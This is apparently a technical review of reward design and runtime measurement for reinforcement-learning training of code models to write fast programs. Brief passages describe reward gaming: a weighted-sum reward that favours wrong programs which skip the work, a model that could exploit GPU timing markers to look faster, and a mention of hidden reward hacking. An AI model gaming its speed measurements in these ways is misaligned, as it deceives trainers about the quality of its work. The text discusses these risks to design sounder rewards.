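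Across 23 problems and 425 reruns, the gap between a program's best and worst score averaged 41.2 percentile points. A program could move from the fastest third to the slowest third with no change to its code. Two reruns would usually differ by less, because the gap is measured over about 18 reruns per problem. The standard deviation was 11 points. The researchers measured this variation outside the full training loop and expected the extra load of training to increase it.

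They then moved all timing to a separate service, which gives each program its own processor core, 1 gigabyte of memory and a 10-second limit. Over about 20 reruns on each of 33 problems, the standard deviation fell to 2.1 points. Less interference from other programs may explain only part of this improvement, because the two experiments used different problems and the local sandbox also ran a program's tests one after another in a single process, where data left over from one test could affect the next.

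The researchers tried four ways to convert local timings into the service's timings, using 36,660 pairs of measurements, but all four did worse on new problems than guessing the average. Noise in the local timings also looked like useful variation, so 81.1% of problems passed the spread filter on local timings, compared with 48.2% on the service's timings. A team that built its dataset on busy machines could therefore select many problems just because their timings were noisy.

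A separate service can also fail. If each test has a 0.1% chance of returning no usable result, a program with 150 tests has a 14% chance of losing at least one result. Failures also came in bursts, and in the worst burst about 42% of executions fell back to the local sandbox. For correctness tests, the researchers accepted the local verdict. For speed tests, they never used the local time, and they counted a program that succeeded only locally as having reached the 10-second limit. This prevents false rewards for fast local runs, but it can penalise a good program during an outage.

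### Timings that go out of date

Running every human solution again whenever the model writes a program would be too expensive, so a trainer usually stores their times. Those times become misleading when the service changes. Chambon and colleagues re-ran human solutions to 33 problems, which gave almost 27 million measurements, and fitted a straight line:

current time = 0.6306 × stored time + 0.0529 seconds

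The service had become faster on long tests but had gained a fixed overhead of about 53 milliseconds, so the drift correction changes a stored time of 1 second to 0.68 seconds and one of 0.05 seconds to 0.084. It raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh rankings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order. The correction keeps the stored times in the same order but changes where a newly timed program falls among them.

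Multiplying the stored human timings by a single number made the comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. The model's programs had an average percentile of 48 against fresh human timings, 68 against the uncorrected stored timings, and 86 after the best single multiplier was applied. The straight-line correction gave 39, so it still made the model look about 9 points faster than it was. A bias of this kind can be present even when the rank correlation is high.

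A later recalibration gave almost the same slope but an overhead of 38 milliseconds. That 15-millisecond difference greatly affects strict scores. When the researchers lowered the assumed overhead by about that much, without re-running anything, the share of a correctness-trained model's programs that counted as correct and among the fastest 10% fell from 38.8% to 1.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, so comparisons between models were much more reliable than absolute scores.

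Training was less sensitive. When the researchers trained eight models with slightly different corrections, the final scores typically varied by 3 points or less, and the same was true with a second reward. GRPO compares attempts timed close together, so an error that affects all of them partly cancels. Recalibration therefore matters most before an evaluation or after a change to the machines or the sandbox.

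Timing the reference again alongside the new program avoids much of this trouble. *SWE-Perf* (2025), a benchmark for speeding up real software projects, re-times the original code even when stored timings are available, and credits only statistically significant gains. But re-timing doesn't help when the workload is too small to show a difference in speed.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) replays the reference patches from three such benchmarks, the official code changes they use as examples of a real improvement, on four types of Google Cloud machine. A patch passes only if it beats the original program in every round on every machine. According to a summary on Vaughan's personal blog (2026), 411 of 498 patches passed in SWE-fficiency and 39 of 102 in GSO, but only 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf, where many had almost no effect on running time. The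 criterion is strict, since a real improvement with a 95% chance of winning each of 12 rounds would win all of them only 54% of the time. A patch that fails may therefore still be useful, but it is a poor standard to base a reward on.

### A timing procedure

The programs should run on machines that do nothing else, with fixed limits on cores and memory and, where possible, a fixed processor speed. Separate cores still share some cache and the connection to main memory, so it helps to keep the number of simultaneous programs constant.

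Each program should run once as an untimed warm-up, because the first run may have to load files from disk or compile code. The exception is a program whose users wait through start-up every time they run it, such as a short command-line tool.

The trainer should then time several runs and take their median. Interruptions can make a program run much slower, but nothing makes it run much faster than its true speed, so a few bad runs can distort the mean. When the noise is normally distributed, however, the median needs about 1.6 times as many runs as the mean for the same precision. A trainer can save runs by timing every program once or twice and repeating only the close comparisons. In the earlier example, detecting a gap of 100 milliseconds took one run of each program, while detecting a gap of 20 milliseconds took 25 runs of each.

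Repeats help only if their errors are independent. If the machine slows by 20% after all the reference runs and before all the candidate's runs, an equally fast candidate will look 20% slower however many repeats there are. Alternating runs of the two programs spreads the slowdown over both. Dividing the reference's time by the candidate's then cancels most proportional changes, but a fixed overhead remains. A reference that takes 200 milliseconds and a candidate that takes 100 have a speedup of 2. Adding 50 milliseconds of overhead to both reduces it to 250 / 150, or 1.67. Timing an empty program gives an estimate of the overhead to subtract.

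Before training starts, the designer should time pairs of identical programs under a realistic load, as Shypula and colleagues did. If 95% of the pairs differ by less than 8%, there is little reason to treat smaller differences as real when setting the reward. The test is worth repeating after any change to the system. Timing a fixed set of programs with known running times can also reveal slowdowns during training. Chambon and colleagues considered this but did not use it, because a small set gives noisy estimates and a large one takes up capacity that training needs on the service that runs the programs. For their evaluations, they shuffled the tests from all the models together and ran them at the same time, including human solutions for calibration.

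### Timing on a GPU

Chambon and colleagues timed only Python programs on ordinary processors. Timing a GPU kernel needs extra care because GPUs work asynchronously. The main processor puts a task in the GPU's queue and usually carries on without waiting for the result. If a timer on the main processor stops as soon as the call returns, it records only the time taken to queue the task. If queuing takes 10 microseconds and the kernel takes 2 milliseconds, the kernel will look 200 times as fast as it is.

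To time a GPU kernel, the timing code should wait for all earlier GPU work to finish, start the timer, launch the kernel, and wait again before stopping the timer. It can also place time markers in the GPU's queue before and after the kernel, which excludes most CPU delays. Markers in one queue can miss work that the program sends to another, and a model could exploit this deliberately, so the timing code should still wait for the whole device at the end.

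Warm-up matters more on a GPU, since the first call may compile the kernel, load libraries and set aside memory. GPUs also tend to lower their clock speed as they heat up, which is another reason to fix the speed or alternate with a reference. A kernel that takes only a few microseconds is too short to time reliably, so it is usually timed over many launches and the total divided by their number. If every launch uses the same data, that data may stay in the GPU's cache and make the kernel run faster than it would in real use. Rotating through enough different inputs to overflow the cache gives a more realistic time.

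## Turning a measured cost into a reward

Each attempt produces a pass or fail from the tests and a running time in seconds, which the trainer must combine into a single reward. GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in a group, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. However, the way the trainer combines correctness with speed can change which programs training reinforces.

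Suppose the model writes four programs for one task. Program A gives wrong answers and takes 0.1 seconds. Programs B, C and D are correct and take 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4 seconds. A sensible reward should rank D first, then C, then B, and A last.

### Adding speed to correctness

The most obvious reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w × c + (1 − w) × v

Here c is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, v is a speed score between 0 and 1, and w is the weight on correctness. For times up to 2 seconds, a simple speed score is v = 1 − t/2, where t is the time in seconds.

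| | A (wrong, 0.1 s) | B (2.0 s) | C (1.0 s) | D (0.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed score | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reward, weights 50/50 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reward, weights 40/60 in favour of speed | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

With equal weights, the programs are ranked correctly, but A, the wrong program, scores almost as high as B, the slow correct one. With 60% of the weight on speed, A scores higher than B. The mean reward is then about 0.64, so A's advantage is −0.07 and B's is −0.24. Training would discourage the correct program more than three times as strongly as the wrong one.

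A wrong program gets a higher reward than a correct one whenever (1 − w) times the difference in their speed scores is greater than w, the weight on correctness. The speed scores can differ by at most 1, so a w of at least 0.5 prevents this, but it does not help when every attempt in a group fails. With equal weights, two wrong programs that take 0.1 and 1.9 seconds get rewards of 0.475 and 0.025, and so advantages of +0.225 and −0.225. Training then reinforces the faster program just because it stops early, which is easiest to do by skipping the work. On hard tasks, many groups contain only failed attempts.

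Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used a weighted sum to train a 3-billion-parameter model that revises a program over several rounds. In each round the model sees the current program and its measured cost, then writes a new version. The reward adds three weighted terms, for format, correctness and efficiency. The correctness term is 1 for repairing a failing program, 0.5 for keeping a working one correct, −0.5 for leaving a failing one broken and −1 for breaking a working one. The efficiency term is:

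efficiency = tanh((old cost − new cost) / old cost)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Halving the cost gives a score of tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, and no slowdown can score below −1.

The efficiency term does not depend on correctness, and this can produce odd results. Suppose the current program is wrong and takes 0.5 seconds. With equal weights, a correct version that takes 2.0 seconds earns 1 + tanh(−3), or about 0.005, before the format term. A version that is still wrong but takes 0.1 seconds earns −0.5 + tanh(0.8), or about 0.16. (This assumes that the sandbox reports the actual running time of a failed program.)

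On 300 test problems, the untrained model passed 28% and the trained one passed 61.7% after eight rounds of revision. The share of problems on which its program was faster than every human solution rose from 0.67% to 8.00%, but the share on which it was slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33% (one problem) to 7.33% (22 problems). The larger number of passing programs explains only part of that increase, because the share of passing programs that were slower than every human solution also rose, from about 1% to 12%. Du and colleagues describe this as a side effect of wider exploration. They did not train the same model with a different reward, so the weighted sum may not be the cause.

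### Paying for speed only after the tests pass

A correctness gate removes the problem at its source, because every wrong program gets the same low reward:

reward = 0 if the program is wrong, and b + (1 − b) × v if it is correct

With b = 0.5, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The correct programs keep the rewards they had under equal weights, while A drops from 0.475 to 0. Every wrong program now earns 0, however quickly it stops. If b, the minimum reward for a correct program, were zero, the slow but correct B would earn 0, the same as a wrong program.

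A speed reward gated on correctness can still do little to make programs faster. Chambon and colleagues tried a simple version on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, giving correct programs a higher reward for a lower average running time. Compared with correctness-only training on the same improved tests, this raised the share of programs that were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions only from 20.6% to 21.7%, and lowered the share of correct programs from 46.9% to 43.1%. Converting the times to logarithms gave similar results (21.2% and 42.5%). With the original short tests, neither version did much better than ordinary training.

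One likely reason is that raw seconds, like raw GFLOPS, are hard to compare between tasks, so the reward mostly reflects long-running tasks. Most other designs therefore compare each program with something specific to its task.

### Ways of scoring speed

To compare the designs, suppose that a plain baseline program for the same task takes 2.0 seconds and an expert's takes 0.5 seconds. Suppose also that, of ten human solutions, eight are faster than B, five than C and one than D.

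| Reward | Formula for a correct program | A (wrong) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup ratio | baseline time / program time | −1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Logarithm with a cap | 1.4 + min(0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², 1.5) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.775 | 2.9 |
| Rank | 1 − share of human solutions that are faster | −1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Time limit of 1.5 s | 1 within the limit, −1 otherwise | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
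| Milestones | 1, or 2 for beating the baseline by 5%, or 3 for also beating the expert by 5% | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the gap closed | progress from the baseline time to the expert time, plus bonuses | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| One pass mark | 1 if among the fastest 30% of human solutions, −1 otherwise | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The speedup ratio is the easiest to understand, and Nichols and colleagues used a version of it, but it has no upper limit. If four correct programs have speedups of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 60, the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives them advantages of −0.59, −0.58, −0.57 and +1.73. A program that is 50% faster than the baseline then gets almost the same advantage as one that is no faster. The speedup of 60 may also be a timing error.

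Taking a logarithm reduces this effect, because going from 1 to 2 then counts the same as going from 4 to 8. A cap limits the reward from any single measurement. The formula in the table also squares the logarithm, which further reduces the reward for small speedups.

Ranking a program among human solutions adjusts for the task's difficulty and the room for improvement. This method needs a good collection of human solutions, and where many of them take nearly the same time, a tiny change in timing can move a program several places. Chambon and colleagues compared 17 ways of turning many timings into one rank. They chose the average percentile across tests, which they had also used to check their sandbox. When the measurements were repeated, these averages changed by about 3 percentile points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

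A time limit, milestones or a pass mark turn the measurement into a few fixed reward levels. The strictest form, the collapsed reward, has a single pass mark for "correct and fast enough". In the example, program C is correct and twice as fast as the baseline but misses the pass mark, so it scores the same as program A, which is wrong. A collapsed reward has a built-in correctness gate, because no wrong program can reach the pass mark.

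### The same model under different rewards

Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with each main type of reward, using the same tests and number of training steps. In these runs they measured a program's speed by its rank among human solutions. The binary speed signal was whether the program ranked in the fastest 30%, while the graded signals used the rank as a continuous number or divided it into a few levels. The table gives the percentage of programs that met each standard after training.

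| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| One pass mark (collapsed, binary) | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |
| Gate with binary speed credit | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| Gate with several levels of speed credit | 47.1 | 27.5 | 15.5 |
| Gate with continuous speed credit | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 |
| Weighted sum, binary | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 |
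| Correctness and speed as separate tasks, binary | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 |
| Speed only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When rewarded for speed alone, the model lost its ability to write correct programs. The weighted sum lowered correctness by 11 points compared with correctness-only training, and it produced programs that were both correct and fast less often than the pass mark did. Giving the weighted sum several levels of speed credit reduced the loss of correctness, with 39.5% of programs correct, but did not raise the share in the faster half. The binary version of treating correctness and speed as separate tasks did even worse.

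The pass mark and the gate with binary speed credit both kept correctness close to its original level and made the share in the faster half about 1.5 times as large. It is less clear which of the two is better. The pass mark scored 1.5 points higher on the faster half and 1.4 points lower on correctness, but two single runs need to differ by about 2 points before the difference means much. The researchers based that threshold on repeated training runs, which gave a 95% margin of about 1.4 points on a single run's score. The pass mark had a clearer lead, 29.2% to 26.1%, when the researchers repeated the comparison with a reward based on selected tests and time limits instead of ranks.

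The result for the gate with several levels is also uncertain, because the paper reports 27.5% in one table and 25.4% in another for what appears to be the same set-up. If the lower figure is correct, the result is statistically indistinguishable from that of the continuous version.

Each of these runs takes many GPUs for a day or more, so the researchers first screened candidate rewards with a simulator. It used human solutions with known run times in place of the model's programs and calculated the reward each would earn. Better solutions should earn steadily higher rewards, and a reward that almost all solutions or almost none earn is a poor candidate. In later training runs, the share of programs in the fastest 30% was strongly correlated with how closely the simulated reward had followed solution quality (a rank correlation of 0.83 in absolute value). The jaggedness of the simulated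 curve had no predictive value. A trainer with stored timings can run a similar check before training.

### Choosing the time limit

A time limit needs no ranking, but the results depend heavily on the limit chosen. When Chambon and colleagues set a limit of half a second on every test, 47.3% of programs were correct and 29.4% were in the faster half, nearly as good as with the ranking reward. With a 2-second limit, only 22.1% were in the faster half. Most of their speed tests take well under half a second, so a 2-second limit rarely separates a fast program from an ordinary one.

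A limit can instead depend on how long human solutions take on each test. In one set of runs, researchers required a program to be among the fastest 30% on each test separately. They stopped these runs halfway because every attempt received the same reward in too many groups. By then only 31.0% of programs were correct, compared with 40.9% for the ranking reward after the same number of steps. With limits set at the fastest 50% or 80%, about 35% were correct. These limits may have worked poorly because different human solutions are fastest on different tests, so no single solution meets every limit.

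Another method avoids this by first choosing the human solutions with the best average rank over all the tests. The limit on each test is then the time of the slowest solution in that group, so every member of the group meets every limit. When the group was the best 80% of human solutions, 45.0% of the trained model's programs were correct and 29.3% were in the faster half. With the best 20%, only 39.2% were correct. With the best 50%, 45.7% were correct but only 23.6% were in the faster half, a smaller share than with either of the other groups. The strictness of the limits alone cannot explain this pattern. The number of missed limits that the reward tolerates can also be adjusted.

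The trainer can also change which tests count. When the researchers dropped tests on which human solutions averaged more than 2 seconds and ran the rest under the same time limit, they got 46.9% correct and 29.2% in the faster half. Dropping tests above 0.1 seconds removed most of the information about speed and worked no better than training on correctness alone.

When the pass mark is based on rank, its strictness also affects the result. Requiring a place in the fastest 80% of human solutions raised the share of the model's programs in the faster half to only 22.9%. Requiring the fastest 50% raised it to 30.5%, and the fastest 30% to 31.3%. Correctness was 46.2% in all three cases. Once the mark was strict enough to exclude the model's usual programs, making it stricter had little further effect.

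### Larger models

The rewards differed less on CWM 32B, a larger code model. With the pass mark, 70.2% of its programs were correct and 50.4% were both correct and in the faster half. The binary weighted sum gave 68.3% and 49.9%, and the gate with several levels of speed credit gave 70.1% and 46.6%. Correctness-only training on the same tests gave 71.5% and 35.6%. The weighted sum therefore lowered correctness by about 3 points, compared with 11 points on the 7B model.

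The larger model's higher success rate may explain this. If seven out of ten attempts pass, nearly every group contains correct programs, and a fast wrong program is scored against fast correct ones. The weighted sum reinforces early stopping in groups where every attempt fails, but such groups become rare.

The results for the third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, are a reason not to choose the pass mark automatically. After correctness-only training on the improved tests, 60.0% of programs were correct, and 28.7% were both correct and fast enough to rank in the faster half of human solutions. The pass mark raised the second figure to 39.6% but lowered correctness to 55.7%. The gate with several levels of speed credit raised it to 36.3% and left correctness almost unchanged at 59.6%. A user who would rather have a slow answer than a wrong one might well prefer the gate. Chambon and colleagues emphasise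 the comparison with correctness-only training on the original tests, which produced 54.8% correct programs. Against that figure, the pass mark does not appear to reduce correctness.

### Milestones and capped rewards for GPU kernels

Speedups vary more on GPU kernels than on competition problems, so the choice of scale matters more. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs. They used two baselines from PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. One was eager mode, which runs operations one at a time, and the other was torch.compile, which combines and optimises them first. A wrong kernel scores −1 and a correct one scores 1. The score rises to 2 if the kernel takes at least 5% less time than eager mode, and to 3 if it also takes at least 5% less time than the torch.compile version.

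Dai and colleagues then trained the model again with the speedup over torch.compile as the reward for correct kernels, and still −1 for wrong ones. On the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark for GPU kernels, correctness was similar, at 98.8% with milestones and 96.8% with the raw speedup. But 96.8% of the kernels beat torch.compile with milestones, compared with 60.4% with the raw speedup, and the average speedup was 2.11 compared with 1.25. They attribute the difference to outliers, noisy ratios and a bias towards kernels that are easy to speed up.

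Milestones produced larger speedups even though the reward stops rising once a kernel beats torch.compile by 5%. This may be partly because beating an optimising compiler often takes a different design, which then saves far more than 5%. The evaluation also counted the fastest correct kernel from each session, so an agent that kept experimenting got credit for its best attempt. The study compares one set of milestones with one uncapped ratio, so it does not show whether a capped ratio or a logarithm would have done equally well.

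Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, used a capped logarithm to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on kernels for AMD GPUs. A kernel earns 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct results, and a speed bonus:

bonus = min(0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², 1.5)

Doubling the speed adds 0.375, but a 10% speedup adds only 0.007, so ordinary timing noise hardly matters. The bonus reaches its cap at a speedup of 4, where the logarithm is 2. In the paper's worked examples, a kernel 2.17 times as fast as the PyTorch version scores 1.87, and kernels with speedups of 5.18 and 9.13 both score the full 2.9. The reward therefore gives no incentive to turn a speedup of 5 into one of 9. The formula must be restricted to speedups of at least 1 because the logarithm of a slowdown is negative, and squaring it would give a kernel that runs at half speed the same bonus as one that runs at double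 speed.

The reward includes credit for compiling because early attempts rarely succeed. If 6% of attempts are correct, a group of eight has about a 61% chance of containing no correct kernel, and under a pass-or-fail reward every attempt in that group would have zero advantage. With credit for compiling, training can still favour the kernels in the group that compile. A speed bonus cannot help here because there is no correct kernel to time.

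After supervised training on example kernels, 10.3% of the model's kernels were correct within three tries on TritonBench-G, a benchmark of 184 kernels. Reinforcement learning raised this to 33.2% and increased the average speedup from 1.19 to 1.46. Liu and colleagues report that the exact cap mattered little, but they give only a qualitative rating. They publish no run with a different speed formula, so the logarithm's contribution is unknown.

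### Grading progress towards an expert solution

The last kind of reward in the table of designs comes from Jing and colleagues, whose training tasks each include a baseline program and an expert's faster version. The main term is the share of the gap between them that the model's program closes:

gap closed = (baseline time − program time) / (baseline time − expert time)

They limit this to the range from 0 to 1. They add 0.16 if the program is faster than the baseline and 0.10 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. A correct program earns this total or 0.15, whichever is higher. Failed attempts earn −0.05 if they contain no usable code, 0 if the code does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong answer. Every correct program therefore scores above every failed attempt, and failed attempts score higher the further they get.

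In the running example, C closes two thirds of the gap and gets 0.67 + 0.16 = 0.83. D is faster than the expert's program and gets the maximum, 1.26. B is no faster than the baseline and gets 0.15.

Without the bonus for beating the baseline, any program that closed less than 15% of the gap would get the minimum reward of 0.15, the same as a program that closed none of it. With the bonus, a program that closes 10% of the gap earns 0.26. A program that appears marginally faster than the baseline because of timing noise gains only 0.01, since it would have received the minimum anyway.

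However, dividing by the gap can magnify timing noise. If the baseline takes 1.00 second and the expert's program takes 0.95, a timing error of 0.02 seconds changes the score by 0.4. This reward therefore suits tasks on which the expert's program is much faster than the baseline.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open model, on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 others. They also trained versions with simpler rewards or with one part of the reward removed. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test tasks, and the last is a percentage of the correct programs.

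| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least as fast as expert | Correct programs no faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
| No bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| No bonus for matching the expert | 39.9 | 31.0 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| No credit for partly successful failures | 39.5 | 31.0 | 19.0 | 21.5 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
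| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 36.6 |
| Before training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 26.5 |

The full reward did best on every measure, but removing one part at a time gave puzzling results. Without a bonus of 0.10 that only the fastest programs earn, correctness fell by almost 15 points, leaving the model well behind one trained on correctness alone. Such a small change in the reward for very fast programs seems unlikely to have had this effect directly. Chance differences between training runs may be responsible, since each version was trained only once, with the same random seed. Jing and colleagues say these results cannot establish that each part is necessary.

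The last column is more consistent. With correctness-only training, 37% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with between 15% and 22% for every reward that included speed. There is therefore stronger evidence that a speed reward changes which correct programs the model writes than there is for this exact formula.

Expert solutions are expensive to obtain, so the researchers also tried using the times of correct programs written by GPT-5.4, a stronger model. With these times, 50.3% of programs were correct and 42.8% were faster than the baseline, which was most of the benefit of using expert solutions. On problems from another benchmark that both the original and the fully trained model could solve, the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster on average than the original's.

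### Graded or binary rewards

A graded reward keeps more of the measurement than a pass mark does. With a pass mark at the fastest 30% of human solutions, a program earns nothing extra for moving from the slowest tenth to the middle, or for getting faster once it has passed. But a graded reward also keeps measurement noise. Suppose the model writes the same correct program eight times, and its measured rank varies by 3 percentile points. The graded rewards would differ by about 0.03 even though the programs are identical. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, as in the original GRPO, these random differences become advantages of about ±1, as large as those between right and wrong answers on other problems. With a pass mark, all eight copies usually get the same reward, so their advantages are zero, but a program very close to the mark may pass or fail by luck.

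Chambon and colleagues think continuous speed credit did worse than a few levels because of timing noise, which the levels partly filter out. They link the lead of binary rewards over several levels to an observation from work on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, that simple binary rewards can help avoid hidden reward hacking. Their results suggest that graded rewards also did worse because they separated fast and slow correct programs too little. In the continuous version, speed credit made up half of the reward range, and 24.3% of programs reached the faster half. Reducing speed's share to a third gave 21.9%, and a quarter gave 21.4%, close to the 20.6% from correctness-only training. When most of the range separates right from wrong, the rewards for two correct programs of different speeds may differ by only a few tenths, so training only weakly favours the faster one. A pass mark that only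 the faster program meets puts the whole range between them. A graded reward might therefore do better if it spread correct programs further apart, but the researchers did not test this.

The other studies appear to disagree, but they made different comparisons. Dai and colleagues found that a few fixed levels beat an uncapped ratio, which gives limited support to Chambon and colleagues' results. Jing and colleagues found that a graded reward beat correctness-only and time-only rewards, but they did not test a reward with a pass mark for speed. Only Chambon and colleagues compared binary and graded rewards using the same measurement of speed. They judged the results by whether programs met a standard, such as being in the faster half, and not by average running time. This scoring may favour a reward with a pass mark, although the binary reward also did best at the stricter standard of the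 fastest 10%, which was not its training target.

The models also differed in ability before training. The 7B model in Chambon and colleagues' study could already write some fast, correct programs, so a group of attempts had a fair chance of containing one that reached the threshold. Qwen3-32B initially solved only 11% of the tasks in Jing and colleagues' study, so with a single strict threshold, every attempt in most groups would have earned the same reward. The speedups in that study were also large enough to detect despite noise of a few per cent, with a median of 4.8 among the trained model's programs that beat the baseline.

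If the model already reaches the speed target on a reasonable share of tasks, the trainer can start with a pass mark. If it seldom does, a gate with two or three levels is safer, because slow correct programs still get a higher reward than wrong ones. Fine grading makes most sense when speedups are large compared with the timing noise measured on identical programs. The reward then needs a cap, and the levels for correct programs should be far enough apart for speed to affect training.

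## Training on rewards that are rare and noisy

A speed requirement makes successful attempts rarer. Suppose a model solves a task in 40% of its attempts, and a fifth of those correct programs are fast enough to reach a pass mark. If training rewards only correctness, a group of eight attempts has less than a 2% chance of having zero advantage. With the pass mark, only 8% of attempts succeed, and the chance that all eight fail, leaving the group with zero advantage, is 0.92^8, or 51%. When Chambon and colleagues trained a 7B model with binary speed rewards, around 40 to 50% of groups had zero advantage early in training.

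The successes that remain are also less reliable, because running times vary. An attempt that succeeds through a lucky timing may be the only success in its group, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly.

### Changes to GRPO

Chambon and colleagues made five changes to GRPO to cope with this. They used the same changes for all the rewards compared in the previous section, so the changes do not explain the differences between those rewards. They report measured gains for two, larger batches and an age limit on attempts, and justify the rest mainly by argument.

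They began by increasing the number of attempts per task. If 8% of attempts succeed, the chance that every attempt in a group fails falls from 51% with 8 attempts to 26% with 16 and 7% with 32. More attempts don't help with tasks for which the model never writes a fast enough program. A larger group also gives a steadier average to compare each attempt with. Training took less time overall because the trainer threw away fewer groups.

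But each update then covers fewer tasks, so one inaccurate runtime measurement can have a large effect on it. The researchers therefore also enlarged the batch, the set of attempts used for each update. Depending on the reward, this raised the share of correct programs by 10 to 25% in relative terms, the share that were also fast enough to rank in the top half of human solutions by up to 35%, and the share that ranked in the top 30% by up to 60%. Even with the larger batch, each update covered only about three tasks, at 16 attempts per task and about 10,000 tokens per attempt.

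The third change was to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Liu, Chen and colleagues had proposed for other reasons. Under a graded reward, seven copies of a correct program might earn 0.50 and an eighth 0.54 because the machine happened to be less busy. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the eighth copy as large an advantage as the only successful attempt out of eight at a hard task.

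| Group of eight attempts | Rewards | Standard deviation | Top advantage, no division | Top advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical programs, one stray timing | 0.54 once, 0.50 seven times | 0.013 | +0.035 | +2.65 |
| Hard task, solved once | 1 once, 0 seven times | 0.331 | +0.875 | +2.65 |

After division, the stray timing counts exactly as much as the only solution to a hard task. Without division it counts 25 times less.

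Dividing by the group's standard deviation also causes trouble with a pass mark, where rewards are 1 or −1. A group of 16 with a single success, which may be luck, then has about half as much total weight in the update as a group of 16 with eight successes. Without the division, it would have less than a quarter as much.

The fourth change is that Chambon and colleagues divide each attempt's contribution by a fixed 32,768 tokens, whereas the original GRPO divides it by the number of tokens in the attempt. Under the original rule, if two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −1, and one is 5,000 tokens long and the other 30,000, each token of the longer attempt gets a sixth of the penalty. Tokens in a long attempt therefore get little penalty if the reasoning leads nowhere and little reward if it ends in a fast program. With the fixed divisor, tokens with the same advantage have the same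 weight. By the end of training, the models used around 9,000 tokens on easy tasks and 16,000 on hard ones, with no particular difference between those trained with speed rewards and those trained only on correctness.

With a fixed divisor, long attempts would outweigh short ones, so the researchers also weighted the group's average reward by length. Suppose a correct attempt of 5,000 tokens earns 1 and a wrong one of 15,000 tokens earns −1. The ordinary average is 0, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, and the update pushes down three times as many tokens as it pushes up. The length-weighted average is −0.5, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, so the total upward and downward pushes (tokens times advantage) are equal at 7,500 each.

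The last change was to discard old attempts. Some machines generate and time programs while others update the model, so an attempt may wait in a queue for many updates. The timing service may become faster or slower during that wait, which makes old and new rewards hard to compare. The researchers balanced the two sets of machines to keep the queue short, discarded groups of attempts more than 30 updates old, and never reused earlier attempts. The age limit raised scores by 5%, though part of that gain may have come from removing attempts written by older versions of the model rather than from more consistent timing.

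### Evidence from a second algorithm

Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each attempt with the average reward of the other attempts in its group. For attempt i in a group of G:

RLOO advantage = reward of i − average reward of the other G − 1 attempts = G/(G − 1) × (reward of i − group average)

They used 64 attempts per task, so the factor G/(G − 1) is 1.016. The RLOO advantage is therefore almost equal to GRPO's without the division, which makes this comparison a useful test of Chambon and colleagues' third change.

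The researchers trained a 7B code model, using instruction counts to measure compute use, and tested it on two benchmarks, EvalPerf and the harder Mercury. The speed scores compare a program's running time with that of reference solutions, and higher is better. They first trained some versions with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better program in a pair. In the version shown here, 90% of the pairs contrasted a correct program with a wrong one, and 10% a fast program with a slow one.

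| Training | EvalPerf speed | EvalPerf % correct | Mercury speed | Mercury % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| RLOO | 82.0 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 87.4 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.8 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

GRPO produced faster programs, while RLOO produced more correct ones. With GRPO, the programs' speed improved sooner, but their correctness declined more later in training than it did with RLOO. Feng and colleagues attribute this decline to GRPO's division, which magnifies small errors in the reward. When they rounded the rewards before applying GRPO to remove tiny differences, correctness became about as stable as with RLOO. The division also magnifies small real differences in speed, which may be why speed improved sooner with GRPO.

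Starting from a more accurate model helped both algorithms. Such a model writes fewer wrong programs, so it can learn about speed from more of each group. But after training with GRPO, the base model, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, reached the highest speed scores, 90.8 and 80.6, with 78.1% and 88.8% of its programs correct. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of programs that a base model writes.

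Harder test inputs also raised the Mercury speed score, by about 2 points, but lowered correctness by about 3. Those runs appear to have used GRPO with the division, so the algorithm may have caused some of the lost correctness.

### Screening rewards before training

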